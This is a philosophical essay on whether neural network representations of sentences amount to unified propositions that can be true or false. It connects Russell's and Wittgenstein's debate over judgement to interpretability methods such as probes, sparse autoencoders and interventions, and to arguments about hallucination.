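# Whether neural network representations of claims are unified propositions that can be assessed as true

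## Claims, lists, and how a network's internal state is read

The unity of the proposition is an old problem in philosophy about the difference between a claim and a list. "The doctor treated the nurse" is true or false. The list "doctor, treating, nurse" is neither, though it names the same people and the same relation. "The nurse treated the doctor" also has these three parts but makes a different claim, which can be false when the first is true. Listing the parts therefore cannot explain what makes something a claim, or which claim it is. Bertrand Russell and Ludwig Wittgenstein argued over what could explain this.

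The same problem now arises in the study of large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what a network does from its inner workings, examine the numbers it computes while processing a sentence. From those numbers they recover who the sentence is about, which relation it mentions and who else the relation involves. Whether this shows that the model has a view on the claim's truth depends partly on what a claim is and partly on what the reading methods measure.

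### Propositions, constituents and judgement

A proposition is what a speaker says with a declarative sentence. A German speaker who says "Schnee ist weiss" and an English speaker who says "Snow is white" use different words to express the same proposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997), a sentence is true or false only because it expresses a true or false proposition. A claim is a proposition that someone puts forward in a sentence.

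Propositions are also what people believe, doubt and deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* defines them as the sharable objects of attitudes such as belief and the primary bearers of truth and falsity. The doctor's treating the nurse is not a proposition, because it is an event and an event cannot be false. One person's passing thought that the doctor treated the nurse is not a proposition either, because other people can think the same thing but cannot share that particular thought. By this standard, the numbers inside a network on a particular run are also not a proposition, though they may at most represent one.

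The constituents of a claim are its subject, relation and object. In the example these are the doctor, the relation of treating, and the nurse. The philosopher McGlone illustrates the point about order with the propositions that Socrates teaches Plato and that Plato teaches Socrates, which have the same constituents but unify them differently. Philosophers disagree about what the constituents are. Russell, in his early work, took them to be the actual people and things that the words stand for, while the logician Gottlob Frege took them to be senses, roughly the ways in which words present those things. This disagreement matters little for networks, since a researcher looks for a representation of the doctor on either view.

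Whether propositions have constituents at all matters more. On the main rival to the structured account, a proposition is the set of possible worlds, or ways things could have been, in which the sentence is true. The two sentences about the doctor and the nurse correspond to different sets, as they should, but the doctor is not a constituent of either set. A well-known problem with this account is that "Bachelors are unmarried" and "Brothers are male siblings" are both true in every possible world, so they express the same proposition, which seems wrong. Anyone who infers that a network represents a claim from the fact that the claim's parts can be recovered is relying on the structured account or something close to it, since if propositions are sets of worlds, a representation of the doctor is not a representation of part of the proposition.

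Judgement is taking a proposition to be true or false, as opposed to merely thinking of it. *On Redrawing the Force-Content Distinction* (Martin, 2019) quotes a passage in which Frege separates three acts: grasping a thought (his word for a proposition), acknowledging its truth, and making that acknowledgement known to others. Only the second is judgement. Someone who asks "Did the doctor treat the nurse?" has grasped a proposition without judging it true or false. Someone who says "If the doctor treated the nurse, the nurse was ill" commits herself to the whole conditional but to neither half of it. The same proposition, that the doctor treated the nurse, occurs in the question, in the conditional and in a plain assertion.

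Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes standing beliefs from active attitudes such as judgements. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep, whereas a judgement is active at a particular time. He suggests that a neural network's standing beliefs would lie in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and its active attitudes in the numbers it computes afresh for each input. He also uses a broad notion of attitude, on which even a thermostat can represent the temperature as being 60 degrees. This makes it possible to ask whether a model takes a claim to be true without first settling whether the model has a mind.

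### From words to activations

Almost all current language models are transformers. Before a transformer processes a text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network then assigns each token a list of numbers, called its embedding. Context plays no role at this point, so "doctor" gets the same embedding in both sentences of the pair.

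The network then revises these lists over many layers (96 in GPT-3, from 2020). Each layer has two components. The first, attention, brings information to a token from other tokens. The network computes a weight for each of those tokens, multiplies what it takes from each by that weight, and adds the results. The second, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), then transforms each token's list separately. The list a network computes for one token at one layer is called an activation. If each word of "The doctor treated the nurse" is a single token, a 96-layer model produces 480 activations for the sentence, counting one per token per layer, and each may contain thousands of numbers.

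Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave researchers the picture of this process that most of them now use. A layer does not overwrite the list it receives. It computes something from the list and adds the result back in. Writing e for a token's embedding, and a and m for what attention and the MLP contribute at each layer, the running total at that token is

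r = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + …

(The formula leaves out some rescaling between steps.) This running total is the residual stream. Each token position has one, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. "Reading" and "writing" are metaphors for matrix multiplication. What one layer adds stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it, so layers near the end can use what early layers computed.

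In models of this type, attention can bring information to a token only from earlier tokens. At the word "doctor" in "The doctor treated the nurse", the residual stream therefore contains nothing about what the doctor did or to whom. The network can combine the parts of the claim only at "nurse" or a later token. It need not combine them in any single place, since later layers could draw on several positions at once. At the last token, the network uses the final state of the residual stream to output a probability for every possible next token.

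### What the reading methods compute

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property of the input from an activation. The usual kind is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose an activation had only three numbers, 0.8, −1.2 and 0.5, and the probe's weights were 2, −1 and 0.4. The weighted sum is 1.6 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 3. Many probes pass the sum through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, as in the formula that *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) gives:

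P(property present) = sigmoid(w · x)

Here x is the activation and w is the list of weights. A sum of 3 gives a probability of about 0.95, which counts as a yes. Geometrically, the weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far an activation extends along it.

The researcher's labels determine what the probe is trained to detect. A probe for whether a sentence mentions a doctor should output yes for both sentences of the pair. To train a probe for whether the doctor does the treating, the researcher has to label the two sentences differently. If there are more than two possible answers, the probe computes a weighted sum for each and outputs the answer with the largest sum. Researchers commonly train a separate probe at each layer, as *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026)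 does, because they do not know beforehand where in the network the information will appear. They then test each probe on sentences that were not used to train it.

Chalmers objects that this is slow work for anyone who wants to know everything a model represents, since standard practice requires a new probe for each proposition. Sparse autoencoders start from the other end and need no labels. They rest on the idea that a feature, a single variable or concept that the network computes with, corresponds to a direction in the residual stream. If so, an activation should be roughly a weighted sum of such directions:

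x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

In this feature decomposition, each d is a feature's direction and each f is that feature's strength in the activation. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to produce such a decomposition. Its first half turns the activation into a much longer list of strengths, and its second half is trained to rebuild the activation from that list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the use of many features at once, so most strengths are zero for any given input. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the texts in which it is active. The result has the form of a list of features with a number beside each. For "The doctor treated the nurse", it might include strong features for doctors, medical treatment and nurses.

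Probes and sparse autoencoders show what someone can extract from an activation, but not whether the model uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with a good enough instrument could work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but that would not be evidence that the pond represents the word.

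Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe finds by intervening on its activations. They change an activation, hold everything else as fixed as possible, and observe how the model's output changes. In a later survey, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) illustrate this with grammatical number. Suppose a probe can tell whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If removing only that information causes the model to produce verbs that disagree with their subjects, the model was relying on it. In the doctor and nurse example, a researcher could follow the sentence with a question about who received treatment, swap the two people in the activation, and check whether the answer swaps too.

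On their account, even a probe and an intervention together don't establish that a state is a representation. The two tests show that the state carries information and that the information has effects, but this is also true of many states that represent nothing. A representation must be capable of being wrong, which requires a theory of what the state is supposed to track. They propose basing that theory on the network's training. Their grammar example covers only one kind of error, in which a model misreads the sentence and registers the nurse as the one who did the treating. A model might also read the sentence correctly and accept it when no treatment took place, and only this second error is a false judgement.

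### Three questions about one sentence

A researcher who has read "doctor", "treating" and "nurse" off a model's activations can still ask three things:

- Are the constituents recoverable from the activations?
- Has the model combined them into one claim, with the doctor as the one who treats?
- Does the model take that claim to be true, or to be false?

The division follows Chalmers's distinction between concepts, propositions and attitudes. His example is a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active. The system could be representing the instruction to kill humans or the instruction not to. A system that represents a complete proposition might believe it, have it as a goal or merely suppose it.

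Recovering the parts of a claim from a representation does not guarantee that the representation combines them. Adding the embeddings of the five words in "The doctor treated the nurse" gives the same total as adding those in "The nurse treated the doctor", because addition ignores order. A probe may well detect a doctor, a nurse and a treatment in that total, but no probe could be used to determine from it who treated whom. A transformer does more than sum embeddings, and attention allows it to process the two sentences differently. But a probe result of "doctor, treating, nurse" would look the same whether or not the transformer had done so.

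A model can also combine the parts of a claim without assessing whether the claim is true. A model that answers "Suppose the doctor treated the nurse; who was the patient?" has to keep track of who did what, but it need not represent whether the treatment happened. To study assessment directly, researchers look for truth directions, which are directions in activation space along which true and false statements separate.

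The disputed inference goes directly from the top of the list to the bottom, from the fact that researchers can read the subject, relation and object off the model's activations to the conclusion that the model assesses the claim. It is not valid without two more premises, that the model has combined the parts and that it takes the combination to be true or false. A defender can reply that the argument was not meant as a proof. Training shapes a network's internal states by how they help it predict text, and predicting what follows a sentence about a doctor and a nurse often depends on who treated whom. A network that keeps the parts available therefore probably uses them. That is a fair reason to expect combination, which experiments can test. It is a weaker reason to expect assessment, because a network can predict how a story continues without taking the story to be true.

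Some would deny that combination and assessment are separate questions. Martin accepts that one proposition can occur both asserted and unasserted, but he argues that a thought is unified by its direct or indirect role in acts such as asserting. If he is right, a network whose states played no such role would contain nothing that counted as one claim. On Frege's view, the same network could grasp claims without judging any of them.

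## What the unity objection demands of a judgement

Between 1903 and 1913 Russell tried several times to explain what joins the constituents of a claim, and he abandoned each attempt. His reasons, and the criticism from Wittgenstein that ended the last one, show what any account of judgement has to explain.

### Analysis and lost unity

Russell (1903), in *The Principles of Mathematics*, considers the proposition that A differs from B. Its constituents seem to be A, difference and B, but listing these three does not give the proposition back. In case the analysis left out how difference relates to A and to B, Russell adds these relations, calling A the "referent" (the thing that differs) and B the "relatum" (the thing it differs from). The result is only a longer list: A, referent, difference, relatum, B. Similarly, adding "the one who treats" and "the one who gets treated" to "doctor, treating,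 nurse" only makes that list longer. Russell concludes that once analysis has taken a proposition apart, listing its constituents cannot restore it.

Russell explained this by saying that a relation can occur in two ways. In the proposition "A differs from B", difference actually relates A to B, while in the list "A, difference, B" it is one more item. The verb "differs" marks the first way and the noun "difference" marks the second. Russell admitted that he could not give a clear account of this distinction.

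Later in the book he distinguishes two kinds of whole. Knowing the parts of an aggregate, such as a collection, is enough to know which aggregate it is, but knowing the parts of what he calls a unity is not enough to identify the unity. *The Principles of Mathematics* gives the example of A, greater than, and B, which can make up an aggregate, the proposition that A is greater than B, or the proposition that B is greater than A. The list of parts already includes the relation "greater than", so the analysis has not left it out.

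The British philosopher F. H. Bradley had raised a related difficulty in 1893, about relations between things and not about propositions. *Bradley on substance, property, and relation* quotes his summary of it as a dilemma. If a relation is nothing to the things it is supposed to relate, it does not relate them. If it is something to them, a further relation has to connect it to them, and that relation needs connecting in turn. "The links are united by a link," as Bradley put it, and the new link also has two ends. If someone explains what joins the doctor, treating and the nurse by saying that the doctor and the nurse *stand in* the relation of treating, there are now four items to join instead of three.

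An endless series of this kind can be harmless. If the doctor treated the nurse, then the two of them stood in the relation of treating, the doctor, the nurse and treating stood in the relation of standing-in, and so on forever. Each step follows from the original fact. The series becomes a problem when each new relation is meant to explain what joined the earlier items, because each explanation then needs another.

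### Judgement without propositions

In 1903 Russell took judgement to be a relation between a mind and a single thing, a proposition, which contained the actual people and things it was about. *On “Props”, Wittgenstein’s June 1913 Letter, and Russell’s “Paralysis”* (Connelly, 2011) describes the problem this created for false judgements. In Shakespeare's play, Othello wrongly believes that his wife Desdemona loves Cassio. On the 1903 theory, loving unifies the proposition by actually relating Desdemona to Cassio. But then she does love him, and Othello's belief is true. A false proposition would have to be unified in the way a fact is without being a fact. Russell came to find such "objective falsehoods" incredible. The phrase "that Charles I died in his bed", he wrote, does not seem to stand for anything, since Charles I died on the scaffold.

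In 1910 he proposed to do without the proposition. When Othello judges, there is no one thing that he judges. There are several things, and judging relates him to all of them at once:

J(Othello, Desdemona, loving, Cassio)

In Russell's multiple relation theory of judgement, J is the relation of judging. Here it has four places, filled by Othello, Desdemona, loving and Cassio, just as giving has three (a giver, a gift and a recipient). Russell called anything with constituents a complex, and he treated complexes of the relevant kind as facts. Othello's judgement is true if there is a second complex, Desdemona's love for Cassio, made up of Desdemona, loving and Cassio, and false if there isn't. Those three exist in either case, so a false judgement still has all its constituents.

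Russell's 1912 chapter *Truth and Falsehood* explains why error mattered so much to him. A person may know a thing or not know it, but direct acquaintance with a thing cannot be mistaken the way a belief can. A theory that made belief too much like acquaintance would leave no room for false beliefs.

Historians disagree about whether this was his main motive. Stevens (2003), in *Re-examining Russell's Paralysis*, emphasises the requirements of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Russell and Alfred North Whitehead tried to derive mathematics from logic. To block paradoxes such as the liar paradox, they had to rank claims into orders, and Russell could justify this more easily if he was ranking judgements rather than free-standing propositions. Whatever his motive, the multiple relation theory had to account for false judgement, and at first sight it seemed to do so.

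### Who loves whom

If Othello believed instead that Cassio loves Desdemona, the same relation of judging would hold between the same four items. The notation J(Othello, Cassio, loving, Desdemona) marks this as a different judgement, but the order of its terms does not explain what makes it different. Historians call this the narrow direction problem.

Stevens traces three attempts to solve the problem. In 1910 Russell relied on the direction of loving, which runs from a lover to a beloved. By 1912 he had seen that this could not work, because loving does not relate anything in Othello's judgement. It is one of the objects that judging relates, "a brick in the structure, not the cement". He therefore said that judging itself "puts its objects in a certain order", but he called this a metaphor and never explained how judging does it.

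In 1913, in an unfinished manuscript called *Theory of Knowledge*, he tried again, starting from understanding, since nobody can judge a claim without understanding it. Take "A and B are similar". Hochberg (2000), in *Propositions, Truth, and Belief*, quotes Russell's remark that being acquainted with each constituent separately, even at the same moment, does not amount to understanding the proposition. The thinker has to unite the constituents. Yet she cannot literally unite them. If A and B are similar, they are united already, and if they are not, no amount of thinking will make them so. Russell's solution was that she brings them into relation with a general pattern, "something has some relation to something". He called this pattern the form and added it to the list:

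U(S, x, R, y, γ)

S is the person who understands; U is the relation of understanding; x, R and y are the constituents; and γ is the form. For Othello this gives U(Othello, Desdemona, loving, Cassio, γ).

The form cannot explain the difference between "Desdemona loves Cassio" and "Cassio loves Desdemona", because both have it. Russell therefore added an analysis of positions, on which "a is before b" means that there is a complex in which a is earlier and b is later. This splits the original claim into smaller ones, such as "a is earlier in the complex", whose terms cannot be swapped, because it makes no sense for the complex to be earlier in a.

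The philosopher Christopher Pincock argues that this brought back Russell's original problem. As Connelly reports the argument, someone who judges falsely that b is before a would need "b is earlier in the complex" as an already unified part of her judgement. But b is not earlier in the complex, so that part would be a false proposition. Russell himself raised this difficulty 21 pages before the manuscript breaks off.

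### Wittgenstein's objection

On 20 May 1913 Wittgenstein brought Russell a refutation of Russell's older theory of judgement. On 26 May Russell showed him a crucial part of the new manuscript, and Wittgenstein told him it was all wrong. Russell could not follow the objection but felt sure it had some merit. In June Wittgenstein wrote that he could now state the objection exactly. He said that "aRb or not aRb" must follow from "A judges that a is in the relation R to b" without any further premise, and on Russell's theory it does not.

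Wittgenstein was asking for a guarantee that whatever a person judges makes sense. "Either the doctor treated the nurse or she didn't" is trivially true, but Johnston explains in *Russell, Wittgenstein and Synthesis in Thought* that Russell at the time used "p or not p" to say that p makes sense. In his *Notes on Logic*, from later that year, Wittgenstein wrote that a right theory must make it impossible to judge that "this table penholders the book". He repeated the point at 5.5422 of the *Tractatus*, which he finished in 1918, saying that the correct account must show that "it is impossible for a judgement to be a piece of nonsense".

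Connelly sees two alterations in the penholder example, which starts from "the book is on the table". The first swaps the book and the table, which gives a different claim that still makes sense. This is the narrow direction problem. The second then replaces "is on" with "penholder", which leaves no claim at all. Historians call the failure to exclude this second alteration the wide direction problem.

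Johnston's reconstruction explains why Russell's theory permits such judgements and why that matters. Its steps are as follows.

1. A constituent can occur in a complex as a term or as the relation that joins the terms. In Desdemona's love for Cassio, the two people are terms and loving joins them.
2. For Russell, the logical kind of a thing depends only on the ways in which it can occur. So anything that can occur as a term can replace anything else that occurs as a term.
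3. In Othello's judgement it is judging that joins the terms. Loving therefore occurs as a term.
4. Iago, the officer who deceives Othello, can occur as a term too. If J(Othello, Desdemona, loving, Cassio) is a possible complex, so is J(Othello, Desdemona, Iago, Cassio).
5. Whatever this new complex is, it is not a judgement that Desdemona Iagos Cassio, because there is no such thing to judge.
6. Russell therefore has to explain why the original complex represents Desdemona, loving and Cassio as combined, when the new one does not represent Desdemona, Iago and Cassio as combined.

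Russell can't explain why the complex containing loving represents a combination and the one with Iago in its place doesn't. The relation of judging is the same in both, so he can't appeal to its power to order things. He can't appeal to the form either, because γ is still there after Iago has replaced loving. On this reading, the nonsense is only a symptom of a wider problem, since a theory that can't explain why the bad complex fails to represent a combination hasn't explained why the good one succeeds.

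Russell's 1918 lectures are the best evidence for the reconstruction. He said that a verb, not a noun, must stand where "loves" does in "Othello believes that Desdemona loves Cassio". He also criticised his earlier theory for putting loving on a level with Desdemona and Cassio, and credited Wittgenstein with discovering that belief is a new kind of fact.

Steps 2 and 5 are open to challenge. Russell held in 1913 that some terms cannot replace others, and Pincock thinks these restrictions rule out the bad complexes. Johnston replies that Russell's own definition of a term gave him no right to the restrictions. That is a good reply to Russell, but a philosopher who defines terms differently could reject step 2. Step 5 depends on the premise that nobody can represent things as combined in a way that is logically impossible. Johnston calls this premise significant but does not defend it.

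### Types or unity

Stephen Sommerville and Nicholas Griffin gave what became the standard reading of the June letter, on which the objection concerns types, the logical categories into which *Principia* sorts things. The missing premise would then state that a and b are individuals and that R is a relation of a type that can hold between individuals. Russell could try adding this premise, but according to Griffin, it is itself a judgement, of a higher order than the judgement that a has R to b. *Principia* builds higher-order judgements out of elementary ones, so adding the premise would be circular, because elementary judgements would depend on judgements built out of them.

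Stevens answers that Griffin conflates types with orders. Only the orders came from the theory of judgement, and *Principia* fixes types independently, so Russell could have used types here without circularity. Stevens's alternative explanation is that Russell wanted everything to be on a single logical level. Russell's judgements consisted of things, not words, so any distinction of type among their constituents would have been a division among the things themselves.

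Peter Hanks, who has since developed his own theory of propositions as acts of predicating, takes Wittgenstein's objection to be about unity. What someone judges must be capable of being true or false, and a collection of Desdemona, loving and Cassio is not. He cites Wittgenstein's insistence in the *Notes on Logic* that anyone who reports a judgement has to mention a whole proposition. Hanks denies that the objection was about types. If it had been, Russell could have stipulated that judging accepts only a relation in the place where loving stands, and it is hard to believe he would have missed so easy a repair.

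Connelly replies to Hanks that Russell had already considered letting the act of judging unite the constituents, and had rejected the idea because they would then be united even when the judgement was false. Connelly adds that order concerned Wittgenstein as well as unity, since in the passage Hanks cites, Wittgenstein complains about mentioning the constituents and the form "but not in the proper order". Pincock objects instead that Russell's theory assigns truth and falsity to the judgement as a whole, so the collection inside it does not need to be true or false.

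Connelly's reading fits the historical documents better, since the letter does mention a missing premise. But the problem Hanks identified remains, whatever Wittgenstein meant. A rule that admits only relations in the third place would exclude Iago and the penholder from that place, but it would not explain why a list of the permitted kind, such as Desdemona, loving and Cassio, amounts to a claim.

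### Five requirements

Together these arguments place five requirements on an account of judgement.

| Requirement | What the account has to explain | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Combination | Why the constituents make up one claim and not a list | Russell's 1903 remark that no enumeration restores a proposition |
| Order | Why "the doctor treated the nurse" and "the nurse treated the doctor" are different claims | The example of A, B and "greater than" in *The Principles of Mathematics*, and the narrow direction problem |
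| Sense | Why nobody can judge that this table penholders the book | Wittgenstein's letter, the *Notes on Logic* and *Tractatus* 5.5422 |
| Falsehood | How someone can represent the doctor as treating the nurse when no treatment took place | Russell's case against his 1903 theory, and *Truth and Falsehood* |
| No added part | What combines the constituents, if it cannot be one more of them | Bradley's regress, and the failure of the form γ |

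A theory can easily meet any one of these demands by failing another. Russell's 1903 propositions had combination and order because a relation actually joined their constituents, but for the same reason they could not be false. His 1910 theory allowed for falsehood but no longer accounted for order and sense. In 1913 he tried to recover combination by adding another constituent to the judgement.

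Sense is the most disputed of the five. Griffin thinks a correct theory has to permit people to judge nonsense, since a sufficiently paranoid man might believe that the prime numbers are persecuting him or that the teapot sneered at him. Felappi (2021), in *It is quite conceivable that judgment is a very complicated phenomenon*, replies that beliefs like the one about the teapot are not nonsense in the relevant way. The types in *Principia* separate individuals from properties and relations, but not teapots from people, so "the teapot sneered at him" makes sense and is false. "Desdemona Iago Cassio" does not make sense, because nothing in it plays the part of a verb. On this reading, the requirement allows irrational beliefs and excludes only constituents that cannot combine at all.

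### Frege's incomplete constituent

Frege thought it a mistake to begin with constituents that are all complete and then look for something to join them. He used the mathematical function as his model. The expression "( )² + 1" does not stand for a number until a numeral fills the gap. Similarly, as Stevens explains, Frege took "… is F" to be incomplete, or unsaturated, and held that something true or false results only when an object fills it. Treating would have two gaps, "( ) treated ( )", which the doctor and the nurse, being complete, could fill without anything further to join them.

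This does well on the five requirements. It adds no part, because one of the original constituents does the joining. The two gaps differ, so it matters who fills which. Nonsensical combinations cannot form, because Cassio has no gap for Desdemona to fill. And since Frege's propositions consist of senses, not people, the sense of "( ) treated" can be complete even if no one treated anyone.

Russell could have taken a similar course. According to Connelly, Wittgenstein had suggested something close to it in a letter of January 1913, in which relations became unsaturated parts of forms. Russell would not have accepted this, because it denied his view, held since about 1898, that relations are real things in their own right. He wanted loving to be something that Othello could have before his mind along with Desdemona and Cassio. Whether or not we share Russell's other views, calling a constituent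 incomplete specifies that it combines with others and how many it needs, but doesn't explain what the incompleteness consists in. This hardly matters in arithmetic, where there is a rule for computing the value of "( )² + 1" from any number, but someone still has to find whatever corresponds to that rule in a mind or any other system that represents claims.

### The reply that the question is confused

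Dorothy Wrinch, a mathematician who had studied logic with Russell, published a defence of the multiple relation theory in 1919. In Felappi's reconstruction, she answered the charge that the theory allows nonsensical judgements by restricting each place in the relation of judging to things of a certain type, so that only a relation can go where loving goes. Hanks thinks Russell could not have overlooked this repair. Wrinch attributed the further complaint, that loving has to function as a real verb inside the judgement and bind Desdemona to Cassio, to "a lingering belief in the unity of propositions". The multiple relation theory holds that there are no propositions, so a critic who asks what unifies them has assumed that the theory is false.

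The philosopher Robert Trueman has argued against this kind of repair, though without mentioning Wrinch. He says the theory can keep names out of the third place only by requiring whatever goes there to function as a predicate. But a predicate such as "loves" has two gaps that must be filled in any complete sentence, so only "Desdemona loves Cassio" can properly fill the place, and Othello is again related to a proposition. Felappi answers this objection with Wrinch's own theory, which allowed a judgement to contain a form with open places together with an assignment, such as x = Desdemona and y = Cassio. The assignment specifies what goes in the places but leaves them open, and only a form whose places are filled is a proposition.

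Wrinch seems right that one can ask what a judgement is without assuming that there are propositions for it to contain. Her reply is less successful at dismissing the problem. She never explained what it is for a type to guard a blank space, and Felappi concedes that Frank Ramsey's complaint about Russell, that it is unsatisfactory to leave the matter there, seems to apply to her too. Something also has to carry out an assignment, or the assignment is another item on the list. Wrinch herself distinguished between having images float before the mind and having beliefs. Anyone who accepts that distinction has to say what it consists in, which raises the old question about combination for mental events.

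### Whether the objection applies to a network

Stevens stresses that, for Russell, Othello's belief related him to Desdemona, Cassio and love themselves, not to words or ideas that stand for them. A network that processes "The doctor treated the nurse" has only representations to work with, so not all of the five requirements apply to it as they did to Russell's theory.

The possibility of falsehood is easier to reconcile with the other demands in a network's case. Russell could not say that thought unites its objects, because uniting Desdemona, loving and Cassio would have made Desdemona love Cassio. A network can join a representation of the doctor to a representation of treating without affecting the doctor, just as an author can write a false sentence. This removes the tension that drove Russell from one version of his theory to the next. We still have to explain what would make the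 joined representation wrong, which depends on what the network's states are supposed to track.

The substitution argument, on the other hand, applies to a network with fewer assumptions. A feature decomposition of the doctor sentence might contain

f₁ · doctor + f₂ · treating + f₃ · nurse

where each word stands for a direction. The direction for treating is a list of numbers of the same length as the direction for nurse. Replacing it with a direction for penholders gives

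f₁ · doctor + f₂ · penholder + f₃ · nurse

which is just as good a vector. Johnston needed a contested principle about terms to show that Iago could take the place of loving. Here ordinary addition allows the exchange. Nothing about the first sum, taken by itself, explains why it should amount to a claim when the other does not. This is a result about the decomposition and not yet about the network. Later layers may respond quite differently to the two sums, and the sum may leave out features that matter.

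A researcher might find a feature that is active whenever someone does something to someone. It would be the network's counterpart of γ and, like γ, it would not help tell the two doctor sentences apart. But Russell's form was one more object for the mind to be related to, whereas an extra feature in the residual stream changes what later layers compute. Latin similarly adds an ending to the noun for the person acted on, and this added part settles who treated whom because Latin speakers interpret nouns with that ending differently. The ban on added parts therefore allows a network to have features for roles or forms, but a full explanation must also include what the rest of the network does with them.

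A network does not meet the requirement of combination merely because a single activation can contain information about the whole sentence. The unity of the vehicle, which does the representing, is different from the unity of the content, which is what the vehicle represents. Johnston draws a parallel distinction for Russell. Judging joins all the constituents of Othello's judgement, including Othello, into one complex, but this leaves open whether the judgement represents Desdemona, loving and Cassio as joined to each other. On this reading, Wittgenstein's objection was about how the judgement represents those three constituents.

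A single vehicle does not guarantee a single claim. Summing the word embeddings of the doctor sentence gives one vector, but the sum stays the same when the roles are reversed. One claim can also be spread across several vehicles. A sentence that runs over a page break still expresses one claim, and a network might represent the doctor at one token position and the nurse at another while its later layers use the two together. Showing that the constituents sit in different places therefore does not show that the network fails to combine them. Having everything in one vector does make it easier for a later layer to use it all at once, which is some reason to look for combination there but does not show that it occurs.

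An account of how a network represents a proposition has to explain why a given activation represents the doctor as treating the nurse, rather than the reverse or merely the two people and the treatment. One could object that the unity of the proposition is a problem about what propositions are, so it doesn't concern networks. If propositions have whatever unity they have, or are sets of possible worlds with no constituents to unify, a network only has to represent one of them. This removes a metaphysical question, but the question about the activation remains. The *Tractatus* answers the corresponding question about sentences by treating a sentence as a picture, in which the arrangement of the names shows how things are arranged. Hanks answers it by appeal to what speakers do when they predicate one thing of another. Either answer could be extended to a network, but only if the network's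 states are arranged or used differently for the two doctor sentences.

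## The view that a network holds concepts but no claims

In a conversation with the biologist Richard Dawkins in 2025, the psychologist Steven Pinker tried to explain why language models state falsehoods so fluently. He said that a neural network generalises from similarity to its training data and blends things that tend to go together, even when they never actually did. He said this happens because "there's nothing in there corresponding to a proposition", such as the proposition that Paris is the capital of France. *Language Without Propositions* (Mácha 2026) develops this remark into an argument. If Mácha and Pinker are right, a network can represent the doctor, treating and the nurse without containing any claim about them.

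### The argument from hallucination

A language model hallucinates when it presents false or fabricated information as fact. Mácha attributes this to two problems. The truth source problem is that models have no reliable supply of truths. Web text contains the myth that people use ten per cent of their brains more often than the correction, and users can be mistaken or try to mislead. The truth representation problem is that models have no internal format for representing anything as true or false. Either problem can occur without the other, since a model trained only on truths might still be unable to represent them as truths. Mácha thinks the second problem causes the hallucinations that interest him most, in which a model produces a confident statement that appears nowhere in its training text.

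Mácha's central argument is that a model must represent truth to produce only truths, and that it must therefore represent propositions, because truth belongs to propositions. But current models, he says, represent tokens and the relations among them, which are neither true nor false. He compares such a model to the bullshitter described by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who doesn't care whether what he says is true. The bullshitter could still tell the truth if he wanted to, because he understands the difference, whereas a model, on Mácha's account, has no notion of truth.

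He also argues that the usual explanations of hallucination are incomplete. A mathematical proof shows that every language model will hallucinate on infinitely many inputs, but it relies on a self-referential construction, and models also make mistakes on tasks that involve no self-reference. Randomness in choosing the next token can produce errors, but models still hallucinate when all randomness is removed. Mácha's most concrete evidence comes from experiments in which researchers edited a trained model. In one he describes, correcting "The capital of Namibia is Namibia" to "The capital of Namibia is Windhoek" made the model less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia. If the network stored each fact in its own place, changing one should not affect the others.

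This is good evidence that networks store facts in an entangled way, but much weaker evidence that they don't represent propositions. Learning one fact can also disturb a person's memory of similar facts, and we don't conclude that the person has no beliefs. Mácha reaches the stronger conclusion partly by defining a proposition as a discrete unit that has a truth value, can be found and modified independently, and is linked by training or design to a checkable state of affairs. But a representation can meet all five requirements from the unity objection without being separately editable. A network could combine the doctor, treating and the nurse in the right order to represent a false claim, while using the same weights for thousands of other claims.

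Mácha himself writes that current models do represent atomic propositions, each spread over a vast number of vectors. That is hard to reconcile with Pinker's "nothing in there", and it suggests that the real complaint is about the format in which models represent propositions.

Frequent hallucination also doesn't show that a model lacks claims. A model could represent a claim while reading it but fail to store it, or store it but fail to use it later. Mácha says that representing truth is necessary but not sufficient for avoiding hallucination. If so, a model could represent truth and still hallucinate for some other reason, and we couldn't identify the reason from its errors alone.

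### Against building claims out of concepts

Mácha agrees with Chalmers that a cluster of concepts is not a proposition, but they disagree about whether propositions can come from concepts. Mácha prefers to start from Frege's context principle, that a word has meaning only in the context of a sentence. He thinks it is a mistake to start with vectors for words and hope to find propositions in the layers above. Chalmers cites experiments that locate factual associations in a model's middle layers. Mácha replies that these layers acquire their role in post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and that edits to them interfere with one another.

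Mácha also objects to Chalmers's use of radical interpretation, the method of assigning beliefs and meanings to a system so as to make sense of it. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that this is possible only if the interpreter considers most of the speaker's beliefs true. Mácha thinks hallucinations are too pervasive for language models to meet this condition. Chalmers had already pointed out that humans give many wrong answers too, and that models are consistently right on many subjects. Mácha replies that human mistakes occur within a system of beliefs that can justify what a person says, while a model generates true and false output by the same statistical mechanism.

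Mácha's charge of pervasive falsehood is hard to assess because he gives no error rate for any current model, and the rate surely depends on the model and the subject. His point about the common mechanism is also not decisive, because a person uses the same vocal apparatus for every sentence she speaks, whether or not she believes it. The question is whether the states that lead to the output differ, and they could differ even though the final step of choosing a token is the same.

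### One vector for each claim

Mácha proposes to represent atomic propositions in the basic vector layer, where models now have vectors for tokens, ideally with one vector per proposition. He takes the idea from Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, in which atomic propositions are independent, so the truth of one never determines the truth of another. In the network, independence would mean that the vectors are orthogonal and that engineers could change one without affecting the others. He presents this as a research programme and doesn't claim to show it is feasible.

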